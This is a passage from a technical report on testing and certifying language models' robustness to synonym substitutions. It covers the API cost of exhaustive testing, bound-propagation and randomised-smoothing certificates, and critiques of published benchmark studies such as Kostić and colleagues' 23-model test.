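| 3 | $102 | $8,174 | $49,044 |
| 4 | $7,589 | $607,108 | $3.6 million |
| 40 | $3 × 10^33 | $2 × 10^35 | $1 × 10^36 |

Whether exhaustive testing of a large language model is feasible depends on how many words may change. Testing every single-word change is affordable even on a leading model. For 1,000 texts of this length, it costs about $6 on Haiku 5.5 and between $514 and $3,082 on Fable 5.2. With two changes, the cost rises to about $1,000 on Haiku 5.5, which many companies could afford, but to at least $80,000 on Fable 5.2. With three changes, it is about $100,000 on Haiku 5.5 and at least $8 million on Fable 5.2.

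A tester measuring worst-case accuracy can stop work on a text at the first damaging version, and so pays these prices in full only for texts on which the model never goes wrong. More robust models therefore cost more to test. If one version in 1,000 is damaging and the tester tries them in random order, the first turns up after about 1,000 queries on average, which cost $1.60 on Fable 5.2 without reasoning.

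### What adds to the bill

Reasoning tokens can easily become the largest cost. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for it at the output rate, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. That rate is five times the input rate on both Claude models here. A tester can switch reasoning off on Haiku 5.5 except at the highest effort settings, but Anthropic rejects any request to switch it off on Fable 5.2, which adapts the amount of reasoning to the task. If Fable 5.2 wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per query, the two-change test of a single text would cost about $4,100 instead of $80.

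The same test can also cost more on a newer model. AWS warns that a request written for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned only when asked to, will produce reasoning tokens when a developer sends it unchanged to Claude Sonnet 5.

Long prompts also raise the cost of every query. The bank whose classifier looks for accidental financial advice might put a 2,000-token policy before each chatbot reply. A query to Fable 5.2 would then have 2,150 input tokens and cost $0.0176 without reasoning, 11 times as much as before, even though the text under test still has 40 words. The two-change test would cost $884.

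A larger vocabulary increases the number of versions to test only if the test allows any word as a replacement. It makes no difference if the tester uses a fixed list of eight synonyms per word. When any word is allowed, even changing a single word can be expensive. With BERT's reduced list of 20,000 words, the 40-word text has 40 × 20,000 = 800,000 versions with one change, which would cost $1,280 to test on Fable 5.2. With 100,000 words, it has 4 million versions, which would cost $6,400.

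Language models can also give different answers to the same input. If the label differed on 1% of repeated calls, calling the model once for each of the 50,241 texts in the two-change test would produce about 500 changed answers even if the wording had no effect. Calling the model five times for each text raises the price from $80 to $402 on Fable 5.2.

Testers also cannot use the best shortcut, a gradient method by Xu and colleagues called EUBA, on these models. EUBA needed about 2% of the queries of a full check on film-review sentences. A similar saving on the 800,000 versions above would cut the bill from $1,280 to about $26. But computing gradients requires the model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not release for these models. Exhaustive testing needs only the models' answers, so it is still possible, but at the full price.

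### What batching and caching save

The simplest way to save money is to batch requests, which means sending many together and accepting a delay. The delay hardly matters for this kind of test, and Anthropic halves the price of input and output tokens in return. OpenAI discounts eligible background requests by 30% for customers who can wait up to two hours, and by 40% for those who can wait up to eight. Even at half price, the three-change test of one text on Fable 5.2 costs about $4,087.

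When many prompts begin with the same text, the company can store its computation for that text and charge much less to use it again. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, input tokens read from the cache on Fable 5.2 cost $0.20 per million instead of $8. Caching works only up to the first difference between two prompts, so the bank should put its policy before the reply it is testing. If the reply came first, changing its second word would force the model to process the whole policy again.

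Caching the policy cuts the price of a query from $0.0176 to $0.0020, and batching cuts it further to $0.0010. The two-change test then costs about $50 instead of $884. Storing the policy hardly affects the total, since it costs only 2 cents each time.

The original 150-token prompt is too short to benefit from caching. AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives a minimum of 512 tokens for Haiku 5.5 and for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. Caching removes most of the extra cost of a long prompt, so the bill drops back towards the prices in the table but not far below them.

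The caching and batch discounts together would not offset the cost of replacing a third word, which multiplies the number of queries by 102. Even if every input token came from the cache and the batch discount also applied, the input would cost an eightieth of the normal price and the output would cost half.

### Falling prices

One objection is that AI is getting cheaper so quickly that a test that is unaffordable now may soon be routine. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 a question in just under 18 months, a 725-fold drop.

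If prices fall by a factor of d each year and one more replaced word multiplies the number of versions by g, the price of the larger test comes down to today's price for the smaller one after

years = ln g / ln d

For the 40-word text, replacing a second word multiplies the number of versions by about 157. At d = 13, the price takes 2.0 years to fall by that factor. A third word takes another 1.8 years and a fourth another 1.7. The tester therefore gains one more replaced word roughly every two years, even though this is one of the fastest price falls ever recorded for a technology. Even the 725-fold drop would pay for a third word but not for a fourth as well. Going from three replaced words to all 40 would require a price about 10^31 times lower, which would take about 28 years at this rate.

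The 13-fold rate may also be too optimistic for this purpose. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, and that two years later it falls 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, the third replaced word takes three years. The rate also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. At the slower rate, the third word takes almost four years.

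A more basic problem is that these figures track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, and that model changes over time. Robustness is a property of a particular model, so if a new model matches an old one's benchmark score at a tenth of the price, testing the new one can't establish how the old one responds to "squad" instead of "team". A company that still uses the old model pays the old model's price, which may not fall. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4 at $15 and $75 per million tokens, although the newer Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20.

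Prices for leading models have fallen much more slowly than 13-fold. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did. Leading models may also use more tokens per answer, and *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of running frontier models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year.

The objection does hold for a company that can change models. Sorting news stories does not require the best model, so the company can switch to a cheaper one and test that. If the company's price per query fell 13-fold, the two-change test of 1,000 texts that now costs about $1,000 on Haiku 5.5 would cost about $77. Falling prices will probably make two-change tests common and three-change tests possible for some uses, but testing every combination of replacements in an ordinary paragraph will remain impossible.

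### Free-form answers

So far, the model's answer has been one label from a known list, so a computer can easily tell whether it has changed. But many people use language models to write explanations, summaries and advice, which can say the same thing in many ways. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a refund. The chatbot replies "Refunds take five working days" to the original question and "You should have your money within a week" to a version with one synonym replaced. A computer that compares the two replies letter by letter will report a change. Most customers would probably consider the replies equivalent, but the difference might matter to someone whose rent is due on Friday.

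The definition of robustness has to change too. Instead of requiring f(x') = y, the tester needs a set of acceptable answers, Y(x), and requires

f(x') is in Y(x) for every x' in S(x)

Nobody can write out every acceptable answer in advance, so someone has to judge each reply. For some tasks, the tester can avoid this by asking the model to finish with a number or a choice from a list and comparing only that final answer. This works well for arithmetic, but the test then ignores everything else in the reply. A chatbot could invent a fee and still pass by ending with the right refund period.

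Human readers can manage the one-change test, since reading 320 replies at ten seconds each takes just under an hour. In the two-change test, a single original question has 50,240 altered versions, and reading the replies to them would take about 140 hours.

A second language model could instead compare each reply with the original one. If each comparison takes 500 input tokens and 10 output tokens, this adds about $3 to the cost of the two-change test with Haiku 5.5 as the judge, or $221 with Fable 5.2. Both are affordable, but the judge's mistakes are a more serious problem. Because the judge is also a language model, its verdict may depend on whether a reply says "refund" or "reimbursement". If it wrongly reports a change in 1% of cases, it will raise about 500 false alarms on a question that the chatbot handles perfectly. People can check those in an hour or two, but they will not see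 the real changes that the judge missed, and one missed change is enough to make the chatbot look robust on a question where it is not. Testing every version therefore no longer gives an exact worst-case accuracy.

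## Proving robustness without testing every substitution

Nobody can run a model on 10^38 versions of a text, but researchers can sometimes prove that none of them changes the answer. There are two main ways to produce such a proof, called a certificate. Interval bound propagation encloses all the permitted versions in one region and calculates how far the model's scores could move within it. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote of the model's answers on many randomly altered copies of the text, and a large enough majority guarantees that no permitted substitution can change the result.

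### Drawing a box around the synonyms

In the method of Jia and colleagues, the tester finds the smallest and largest value at each position in the vectors of a word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains the vector of every permitted choice for that word. For the 40-word text with 8 substitutes per word, building the boxes requires only 40 × 9 = 360 vectors.

The tester then calculates the lowest and highest values each number in the first layer could take, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and repeats this for each layer up to the scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no version in S(x) can change the answer.

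An invented example with a one-word review, "Gripping", shows the calculation. Each word has a vector of two numbers, a and b, and the model has a single layer:

positive = 2a − b

negative = b

| Word | a | b | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gripping | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| exciting | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| tense | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose the tester permits only "exciting" as a substitute. Then a lies between 1.6 and 2.0, and b between 1.0 and 1.4. The positive score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 1.6 − 1.4 = 1.8. The negative score can't exceed 1.4, so the review has a certificate.

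If the tester also permits "tense", a can fall to 1.2. The lowest positive score is then 2 × 1.2 − 1.4 = 1.0, which is below 1.4, so the proof fails even though the model classifies all three words correctly. It fails because the box includes the corner where a is 1.2 and b is 1.4, and no word has that vector.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) describes bound propagation as sound but incomplete, meaning it never certifies a false claim but can miss a true one. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of an error. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that tighter bounds bring the share of certified texts closer to worst-case accuracy. Attacks can also help check the software, because an attack that succeeds inside a certified region means there is a mistake somewhere.

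### Limiting the number of replaced words

With one box per word, every word can change at once. That is wasteful if the test allows only a few replacements, so Huang and colleagues built a smaller region. For R = 1, its corners are the original text and every version with one swap. For a larger R, they move each of the other corners R times as far from the original. To see why this works for R = 3, let x be the vector of the original text and let d1, d2 and d3 be the changes that three swaps make to it. The text with all three swaps is

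x + d1 + d2 + d3 = (1/3)(x + 3d1) + (1/3)(x + 3d2) + (1/3)(x + 3d3)

This is an average of three of the stretched corners, so it lies inside the region. A sentence with 48 possible swaps needs only 49 corners, whatever the value of R. After the first layer, the method uses ordinary interval bounds. Huang and colleagues say the method takes two passes through the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper, while exhaustive testing of typing errors took up to 1.4 million runs per sentence.

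The bounds were very loose on networks that Huang and colleagues trained normally. To get useful proofs, they also trained the network on its worst-case scores, so that it learned weights that keep the bounds tight. On film-review sentences with typing errors, the bounds then certified nearly as many sentences as exhaustive testing found robust.

This training lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 81.7% for the word network, from 79.8% to 74.2% for the character network on film reviews, and from 89.5% to 87.6% for the character network on news. It also gave the highest worst-case accuracy of the four training methods. The loss was clearly worth it for typing errors in film reviews, where worst-case accuracy was 47 points higher than with the best alternative. For word substitutions, losing 3 points of clean accuracy raised worst-case accuracy by only about 2 points.

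The bounds are also tighter when synonyms have similar vectors, because the region is smaller. When Huang and colleagues switched to vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, the number of examples they could certify rose by up to 33.2%. Jia and colleagues instead added a trainable layer that transforms the vectors before the tester draws the boxes, so that each group of synonyms fills more of its box.

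### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds treat every number in a layer as if it could vary independently of the others. Suppose a layer outputs two copies of the same number, somewhere between 1.2 and 2.0, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8, because it allows one copy to be 1.2 while the other is 2.0. The following layer starts from this overly wide range and widens it further.

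Attention, the mechanism by which models like BERT combine information from different words, adds to the problem. It gives each word a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. Jia and colleagues calculated the upper bound on a word's weight by setting its own attention score as high as possible and all the others as low as possible. But these conditions can't hold for every word at once. With two words whose scores can each range from 0 to 1, both weights get an upper bound of 0.73, even though the weights always add up to 1.

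Huang and colleagues tested only networks with a few layers and expected the bounds to be looser on deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) confirmed this for BERT. Interval bounds gave no usable result, which the paper attributes to their exponential growth with depth.

Newer methods reduce the loss. One, CROWN, expresses each bound as a linear function of the inputs instead of a fixed number, so in the subtraction example the two copies cancel and the answer is exactly 0. Such methods can handle small transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's large language models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tested transformers with one to six layers and a simplified form of normalisation, changing one word at a time. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers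 and large language models are bigger still, so bound propagation is far from certifying the models most people now use.

### Growth bounds

A related approach limits how sensitive the model is to its inputs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a table of numbers, M, in which M_ij is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j. It follows that

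change in output i ≤ sum over j of M_ij × |change in input j|

In the one-word review, the positive score is 2a − b, so its two growth bounds are 2 and 1. Replacing "gripping" with "exciting" changes a and b by 0.4 each, so the positive score can fall by at most 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.2, from 3.0 to 1.8. In this example, the score does fall to 1.8.

Bouri and Saoud derived growth bounds for convolutional networks, for LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and for S4, a newer design that also processes words in order. They then penalised large values of M during training. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also penalises curvature, which is how quickly the slopes change, but it covers only LSTMs and convolutional networks.

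The 2026 paper adds a curvature term to the inequality, but this doesn't tighten the guarantee, although the paper says it does. The added term is never negative, and M already limits the slope everywhere, so the longer formula can't prove anything the shorter one couldn't. Penalizing curvature might still produce a steadier model.

Both papers report high "certified robust accuracy", 84.3% on film reviews for the 2025 method and 90.7% on questions from Yahoo for the 2026 one. These figures are accuracies under one attack, a particle swarm search that takes its substitutes from HowNet, not the share of texts for which robustness was proved. The same film-review network scored only 76.8% under another attack, PWWS.

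Bouri and colleagues also calculated their Yahoo figure of 90.7% using only the texts that the classifier had first answered correctly, which were 63.3% of the total. As a share of all texts, the result is about 0.633 × 0.907 = 57%. The 2025 method scored 67.3% on the same task, apparently on all texts, so the reported gain of 23.4 points may be a loss of about 10.

These results are evidence that growth-bound training helps against known attacks, since a normally trained convolutional network scored 4.9% on the Yahoo questions under the same attack. They don't show how many texts the method can certify. For LSTMs, Bouri and colleagues computed the curvature bound only for the last step of reading in each direction, which doesn't limit how much the effect of a change to an early word might grow before that step.

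### Taking a vote

Randomised smoothing uses only the model's outputs and doesn't require analysing its layers. In *SAFER*, the tester gives each word a list of possible replacements, which includes the word itself. To classify a text, the tester makes many copies, replaces every word in each copy with a random choice from that word's list, runs the model on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The model and the vote together form a new system, called the smoothed classifier.

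The vote is stable because similar words have similar lists of replacements. Suppose "gripping" and "exciting" each have 100 possible replacements and share 95 of them, an overlap of 0.95. If an attacker changes "gripping" to "exciting", 95% of the random choices come from the shared part, and copies made with those choices look the same as they would have without the attack. If the attacker replaces two such words, both choices come from the shared part 0.95² = 90.25% of the time, so only the remaining 9.75% of copies can differ.

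For R replaced words, the share of copies that can differ is at most

q = 1 − the product of the overlaps of the R words

where the tester uses the least favourable synonym for each word, and the R words with the smallest overlaps. In the worst case, all of these copies switch from the correct label to the runner-up. The correct label's share of the vote, p_A, then falls by q and the runner-up's share, p_B, rises by q. The smoothed classifier therefore has a certificate if

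p_A − p_B > 2q

With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A, so the condition becomes p_A > 0.5 + q. The table gives the majority needed when every word has an overlap of 0.95.

| Words replaced (R) | Copies that can differ (q) | Majority needed | Majority needed in a sample of 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
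| 13 | 48.7% | 98.7% | impossible |
| 14 | 51.2% | impossible | impossible |

With fourteen replaced words, more than half of the copies could differ, so even a unanimous vote does not prove robustness. *SAFER* includes a proof that nobody can improve on these limits using the vote shares alone, because for any given shares there is some model whose shares an attacker could move all the way to the limit.

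The last column of the table allows for sampling error. The tester can't classify every possible copy and has to estimate the vote shares from n random ones. For C labels and an accepted error rate of δ, the condition on p_A − p_B becomes stricter by twice

√((ln(1/δ) + ln C) / 2n)

*SAFER* uses n = 5,000 copies and δ = 1%, which raises the majority needed by 2.3 points when there are two labels. With only 1,000 copies, the increase would be 5.1 points. A smoothing certificate is slightly weaker than one from bound propagation because there is up to a 1% chance that an unlucky sample leads to certifying a text that doesn't qualify.

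The number of queries depends on the precision the tester wants, not on the size of S(x). On Claude Fable 5.2, 5,000 label-only queries cost $8, compared with $8,174 for the exhaustive three-word test of the 40-word text.

### How SAFER certifies whole reviews

*SAFER* allows an attacker to replace every word of a film review. This is possible, despite what the table above suggests, because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. The tester links each word to its synonyms, then to the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on. If the cluster has fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the whole cluster as its list. Swapping one member for another then has no effect on the random copies, so q does not increase. Only swaps of words in larger clusters, whose lists consist of their 100 nearest neighbours, reduce the margin.

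Longer lists overlap more but also add more noise to the text. The table gives results for a convolutional network on film reviews.

| Maximum length of list | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Texts with a certificate | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

With lists of 1,000 words, nearly every text that the smoothed classifier gets right has a certificate, but the classifier gets far fewer texts right. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because a chain of synonyms can connect words with quite different meanings. In the comparison in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, *SAFER* gained robustness, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%.

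On the same film reviews, the interval methods of Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues certified 79.7% and 78.7% of texts. *SAFER* did only slightly better with the same kind of network, but its smoothing method also works on BERT, where it certified 87.4%. All three methods did badly on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels. *SAFER* certified 24.9% of these, and the interval methods certified 14.0% and 12.4%.

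### Deleting words instead of replacing them

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) smooths by deleting words at random instead of substituting synonyms, then takes a vote over the model's predictions on the shortened copies of the text. If every word the attacker changed is deleted from a copy, that copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. The certificate therefore covers any replacement word, as well as insertions and deletions, and needs no synonym table.

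With a fixed deletion rate of 90%, two changed words both disappear from 81% of the copies. The changes can affect only the other 19%, so the correct label needs a majority above 50% + 19% = 69%. Six changed words require a majority of about 97%, and no majority is large enough for seven. However, the model receives only about four words of a 40-word text. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense, so *AdaptDel* sets the deletion rate according to length.

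A certificate this broad can be too strong, because it also guarantees that the model's prediction won't change under swaps that reverse a review's verdict, such as "never" for "always".

### Smoothing a large language model

*SAFER* trains the model on randomly altered texts so that it copes better with the noise. A tester who can only send queries to a company's model can't do that, and has to make the copies easier to read instead. That is the approach of Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, who tested ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old by then. Their method has four steps:

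1. Ask a language model which words matter most, and shorten the text to those words.
2. Make 1,000 copies in which random words give way to synonyms, mostly from WordNet.
3. Group the copies by meaning and keep only the largest group.
4. Have ChatGPT-3.5 classify the remaining copies, take a vote, and calculate how many replaced words the majority can withstand.

The last step gives the certified radius, which Wang and colleagues measured on 2,000 film-review sentences, 2,000 news items and 2,000 school mathematics problems. For the mathematics problems, they prompted the model to give only the final number so that a program could count the votes. They compared their method with two earlier ones: RanMASK, which hides words and leaves the gaps, and SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill the gaps.

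| Average certified radius | Film reviews | News | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT, without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

The radius also varied a lot between texts. For film reviews, its standard deviation was as large as its average.

Making and classifying the copies was about 6.8 times faster than with SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up synonyms is faster than asking a language model for them. The method still needs up to 1,000 classifications per text. At the prices given earlier, 1,000 classifications cost 2 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1.60 on Fable 5.2, plus the cost of shortening the text.

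It would be a mistake to treat these radii as strict guarantees, however. The method uses the condition

p_A − p_B > 2γΔ

where Δ is the chance that a random copy keeps at least one of the attacker's words, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often those copies change the answer. Setting γ to 1 would be safe. The appendix to the longer version, *CluCERT* (2025), instead sets it to roughly the winning label's share of the vote, on the assumption that the model's answer is independent of whether a copy keeps an altered word. This can make a real difference. Suppose each copy keeps 2 of 20 words and the correct label gets 75% of a two-way vote. The radius is 2 with γ = 1, but 3 with γ = 0.75.

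The proof also assumes that a copy which drops all of the attacker's words is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text. This would be true if the method left blanks, but it fills them with synonyms of the dropped words, and "thoughtful" and "polite", the pair in the paper's example, have different synonyms. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text. Changing one word of the full text could lead the language model to keep different words, which might change the shortened text in several places. The radii are probably best read as estimates of robustness, even though they are calculated in the same way as certificates.

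### What a certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote, not to the original model. The model may still get a particular sentence wrong when its answers on the other copies would outvote that error. A bank that certifies its chatbot filter by smoothing must therefore keep using the smoothed version, and pay for hundreds or thousands of queries per reply, for the certificate to apply. Bound propagation avoids this problem because it certifies the model itself, although usually only after special training.

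Certificates based on synonyms also hold only for the table of substitutes that the tester chose. Bouri and Saoud object that real attackers can use any words they like. They list *SAFER* with BERT at 9.5% accuracy on film reviews under TextFooler, although *SAFER* reports certificates for 87.4% of film reviews. Both figures could be correct, because TextFooler can use many substitutes outside *SAFER*'s table, and the two tests may also have set up the vote differently. But someone who read only the 87.4% figure could easily expect far more protection than the certificate provides.

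The choice between the methods often depends on who has access to the model's weights. Bound propagation needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Even for the companies that have the weights, the bounds would be far too loose on models of that size. Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so anyone who can pay for the queries can try it, provided the answers are labels or numbers that a program can count.

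## What substitution tests of large language models have found

Substitution tests of large language models have produced very different results, from an average loss of about 8 points on a set of exam questions to changed answers on more than nine texts in ten. Both the models and the tests differ. Three choices that hardly matter for an ordinary text classifier can greatly change the result: which part of the prompt the tester alters, how a program reads the model's reply, and whether the tester checks how often the model changes its answer on an unchanged prompt.

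### Instructions, texts and answer options

A classification prompt contains an instruction and a text to judge. Liang and colleagues tell the model to determine whether a sentence is negative or positive and to reply with only 0 or 1, and their attack changes words only in the sentence. Replacing "determine" with "establish" in the instruction while keeping the sentence the same would test a different risk. A spammer controls the text but normally can't change the instruction, because the developer writes it. However, an unlucky word in the instruction affects every text the model judges.

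*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 that altered instructions. In one, changing words did more harm than changing characters or whole sentences. In the other, paraphrasing an instruction changed which models ranked higher. In multiple-choice questions, testers can also alter the answer options.

### Turning a reply into a label

A text classifier always returns a label from its list, but a language model can write anything. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, give the example of a model that has to choose between sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise, and answers "happy". If the model answered "joy" for the original text and "happy" for the altered one, the meaning of its answer would hardly have changed, but a program comparing the two words would record a successful attack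 unless it treated "happy" as "joy".

The tester needs a fixed rule for converting replies into labels, and has to apply it to the original and altered texts alike. Replies that fit no label can greatly affect the score. The smallest model that Kostić and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, scored 13.3% on questions with four options, where random guessing would score 25%. The program probably often couldn't read its replies as one of the four letters. Refusals also fit no label. Liang and colleagues left out the inputs that a model refused to answer, which is reasonable if the model refuses the original text, but a refusal caused by a synonym is a changed answer.

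Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, gave models open questions and scored the long replies without labels, using a reward model, a program that estimates how good a reply is. They found that robustness tended to fall as developers fine-tuned a model to follow instructions and to match human preferences. However, a reward model can be wrong about which replies have become worse.

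### Answers that change by themselves

Most language models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely word, which removes most of the variation. At higher settings, an attack that keeps asking will sometimes get a wrong answer by luck. If the model answers the unaltered text wrongly with probability e on each call, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n calls is

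1 − (1 − e)^n

| Calls (n) | e = 1% | e = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.2% |

For a fair baseline, the tester should send the unaltered text as many times as the attack queried its altered versions, and count a failure if any reply is wrong. If the attack made 100 calls, running the unaltered text once is not enough. Only the difference between the attack's failure rate and the baseline's is evidence about the effect of changing the words.

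### Fixed rewrites and adaptive attacks

Some testers prepare one altered version of each text in advance and give it to every model, which makes the results easier to compare. Others run an adaptive attack, which uses each model's replies to decide which words to try next. This is better for finding a particular model's weak points, but it also produces higher error rates because it keeps trying substitutions until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

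Like accuracy under attack, accuracy on fixed rewrites can't be lower than worst-case accuracy if every rewrite belongs to the permitted set. But it can be higher than clean accuracy, because a model may correctly answer the rewrite of a question that it got wrong in the original wording.

### The same rewrites for 23 models

Kostić and colleagues ran the largest of the fixed tests. They tested 23 models released in 2024 and 2025, from Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters to Qwen3 with 235 billion, along with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other commercial models of undisclosed size. They set the temperature to 0. A compressed version of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, rewrote three sets of questions with synonyms. For a separate test, it kept the words and changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

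The first set, MMLU, has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to physics. In SQuAD, the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the F1 score measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer. AMEGA has 135 open questions about medical cases, and another language model scores the replies to each case out of 50.

| | MMLU | SQuAD | AMEGA |
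|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy | F1 score | Points out of 50 |
| Average drop, synonyms | 7.72 | 3.38 | 1.25 |
| Average drop, sentence structure | 1.64 | 2.72 | 0.54 |
| Models with a significant drop, synonyms | 22 of 23 | 21 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
| Rank correlation, synonyms | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms clearly lowered scores more than changing sentence structure did, but on SQuAD the difference was small. On AMEGA, most models had no statistically significant drop.

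The last row compares the ranking of the models before and after the rewrites. It uses Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order, minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so the τ of 0.98 on MMLU means that two or three pairs swapped. About nine swapped on SQuAD and 14 on AMEGA.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle, which seems too strong. One of their examples is GPT-4.1 nano, which fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD. Those positions match its score for similarity of meaning. The four models that overtook it had been at most 0.4 points behind on that score. The result is a good reason to ignore tiny differences between models, but the rankings were otherwise fairly stable.

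Average drops can also hide how often the wording matters, because gains cancel losses. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 21 fewer of the 1,000 SQuAD questions exactly right after the synonym rewrite, and the difference was not statistically significant. McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues used, depends on

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

where "lost" counts the answers that went from right to wrong and "gained" those that went from wrong to right. The result has to exceed about 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Since 21² is 441, the two counts must add up to at least 100 or so, which means roughly 60 lost and 40 gained. Some of these changes may be trivial, since an extra "the" can turn an exact match into a miss. Even so, the new wording affected at least one answer in ten, about five times as many as the drop of 2.1 points suggests.

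### A ladder of necessities

The drop on MMLU shows a weakness in the models only if the rewritten questions are equivalent to the originals. Kostić and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed that some motives are more imperative to survival than others. The question asks which approach expresses this idea. Rewriting changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The wrong options changed too: "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit", and "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing".

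In the example chosen to illustrate the method, Llama 3.3 replaced "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "Ladder of necessities", although the prompt had told it to preserve specialist terms. A good student could probably still work out the answer, but the question now tests whether they can recognise the term from a paraphrase rather than whether they know it. In all, Llama 3.3 replaced 12 of the 31 words in the question and its options, far more than the one or two that many substitution tests allow.

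Kostić and colleagues report no check of the rewrites by human readers, so nobody knows how many questions became harder or impossible to answer. A small share could explain the result. Llama 3.3 scored 80.4% on the original questions and 9.3 points lower on the rewritten ones. It would have lost about as much if one question in six had become unanswerable and it had guessed at those. People with the relevant knowledge could test this explanation by answering both versions.

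Llama 3.3 wrote the rewrites and also took the test, but this appears to have given it little advantage. Three other models with original scores of 80% to 81%, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral Large, lost between 8.3 and 9.4 points, about the same as Llama 3.3.

### Do larger models lose more?

On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of a model's size and the number of points it lost. They conclude that larger models were less robust on this task. But a score near chance can't fall much further, so including models that are already guessing makes small models look robust. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, for example, scored 25.7%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and lost only 0.9 points.

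A fairer measure is the share of its knowledge that each model lost. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

K + 0.25 × (1 − K) = 0.25 + 0.75K

so its score above 25% is proportional to K, and dividing the drop by that score gives the share of known answers that it lost.

| Model | Parameters | Original accuracy | Points lost | Share of score above 25% lost |
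|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

The direction is now reversed, with a correlation of about −0.7 between size and the share lost across the 15 models with published sizes and scores well above chance. This agrees with the other two tasks, where Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost less, with correlations of −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA.

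The models also lost similar shares of their correct answers, even though their sizes differ widely. This is roughly what would happen if the rewrites had spoiled a fixed set of questions. It isn't proof, since the models could all depend on familiar terms to a similar degree, but it is another reason to suspect that a good part of the drop comes from flaws in the rewritten questions.

### Early attacks on fine-tuned models

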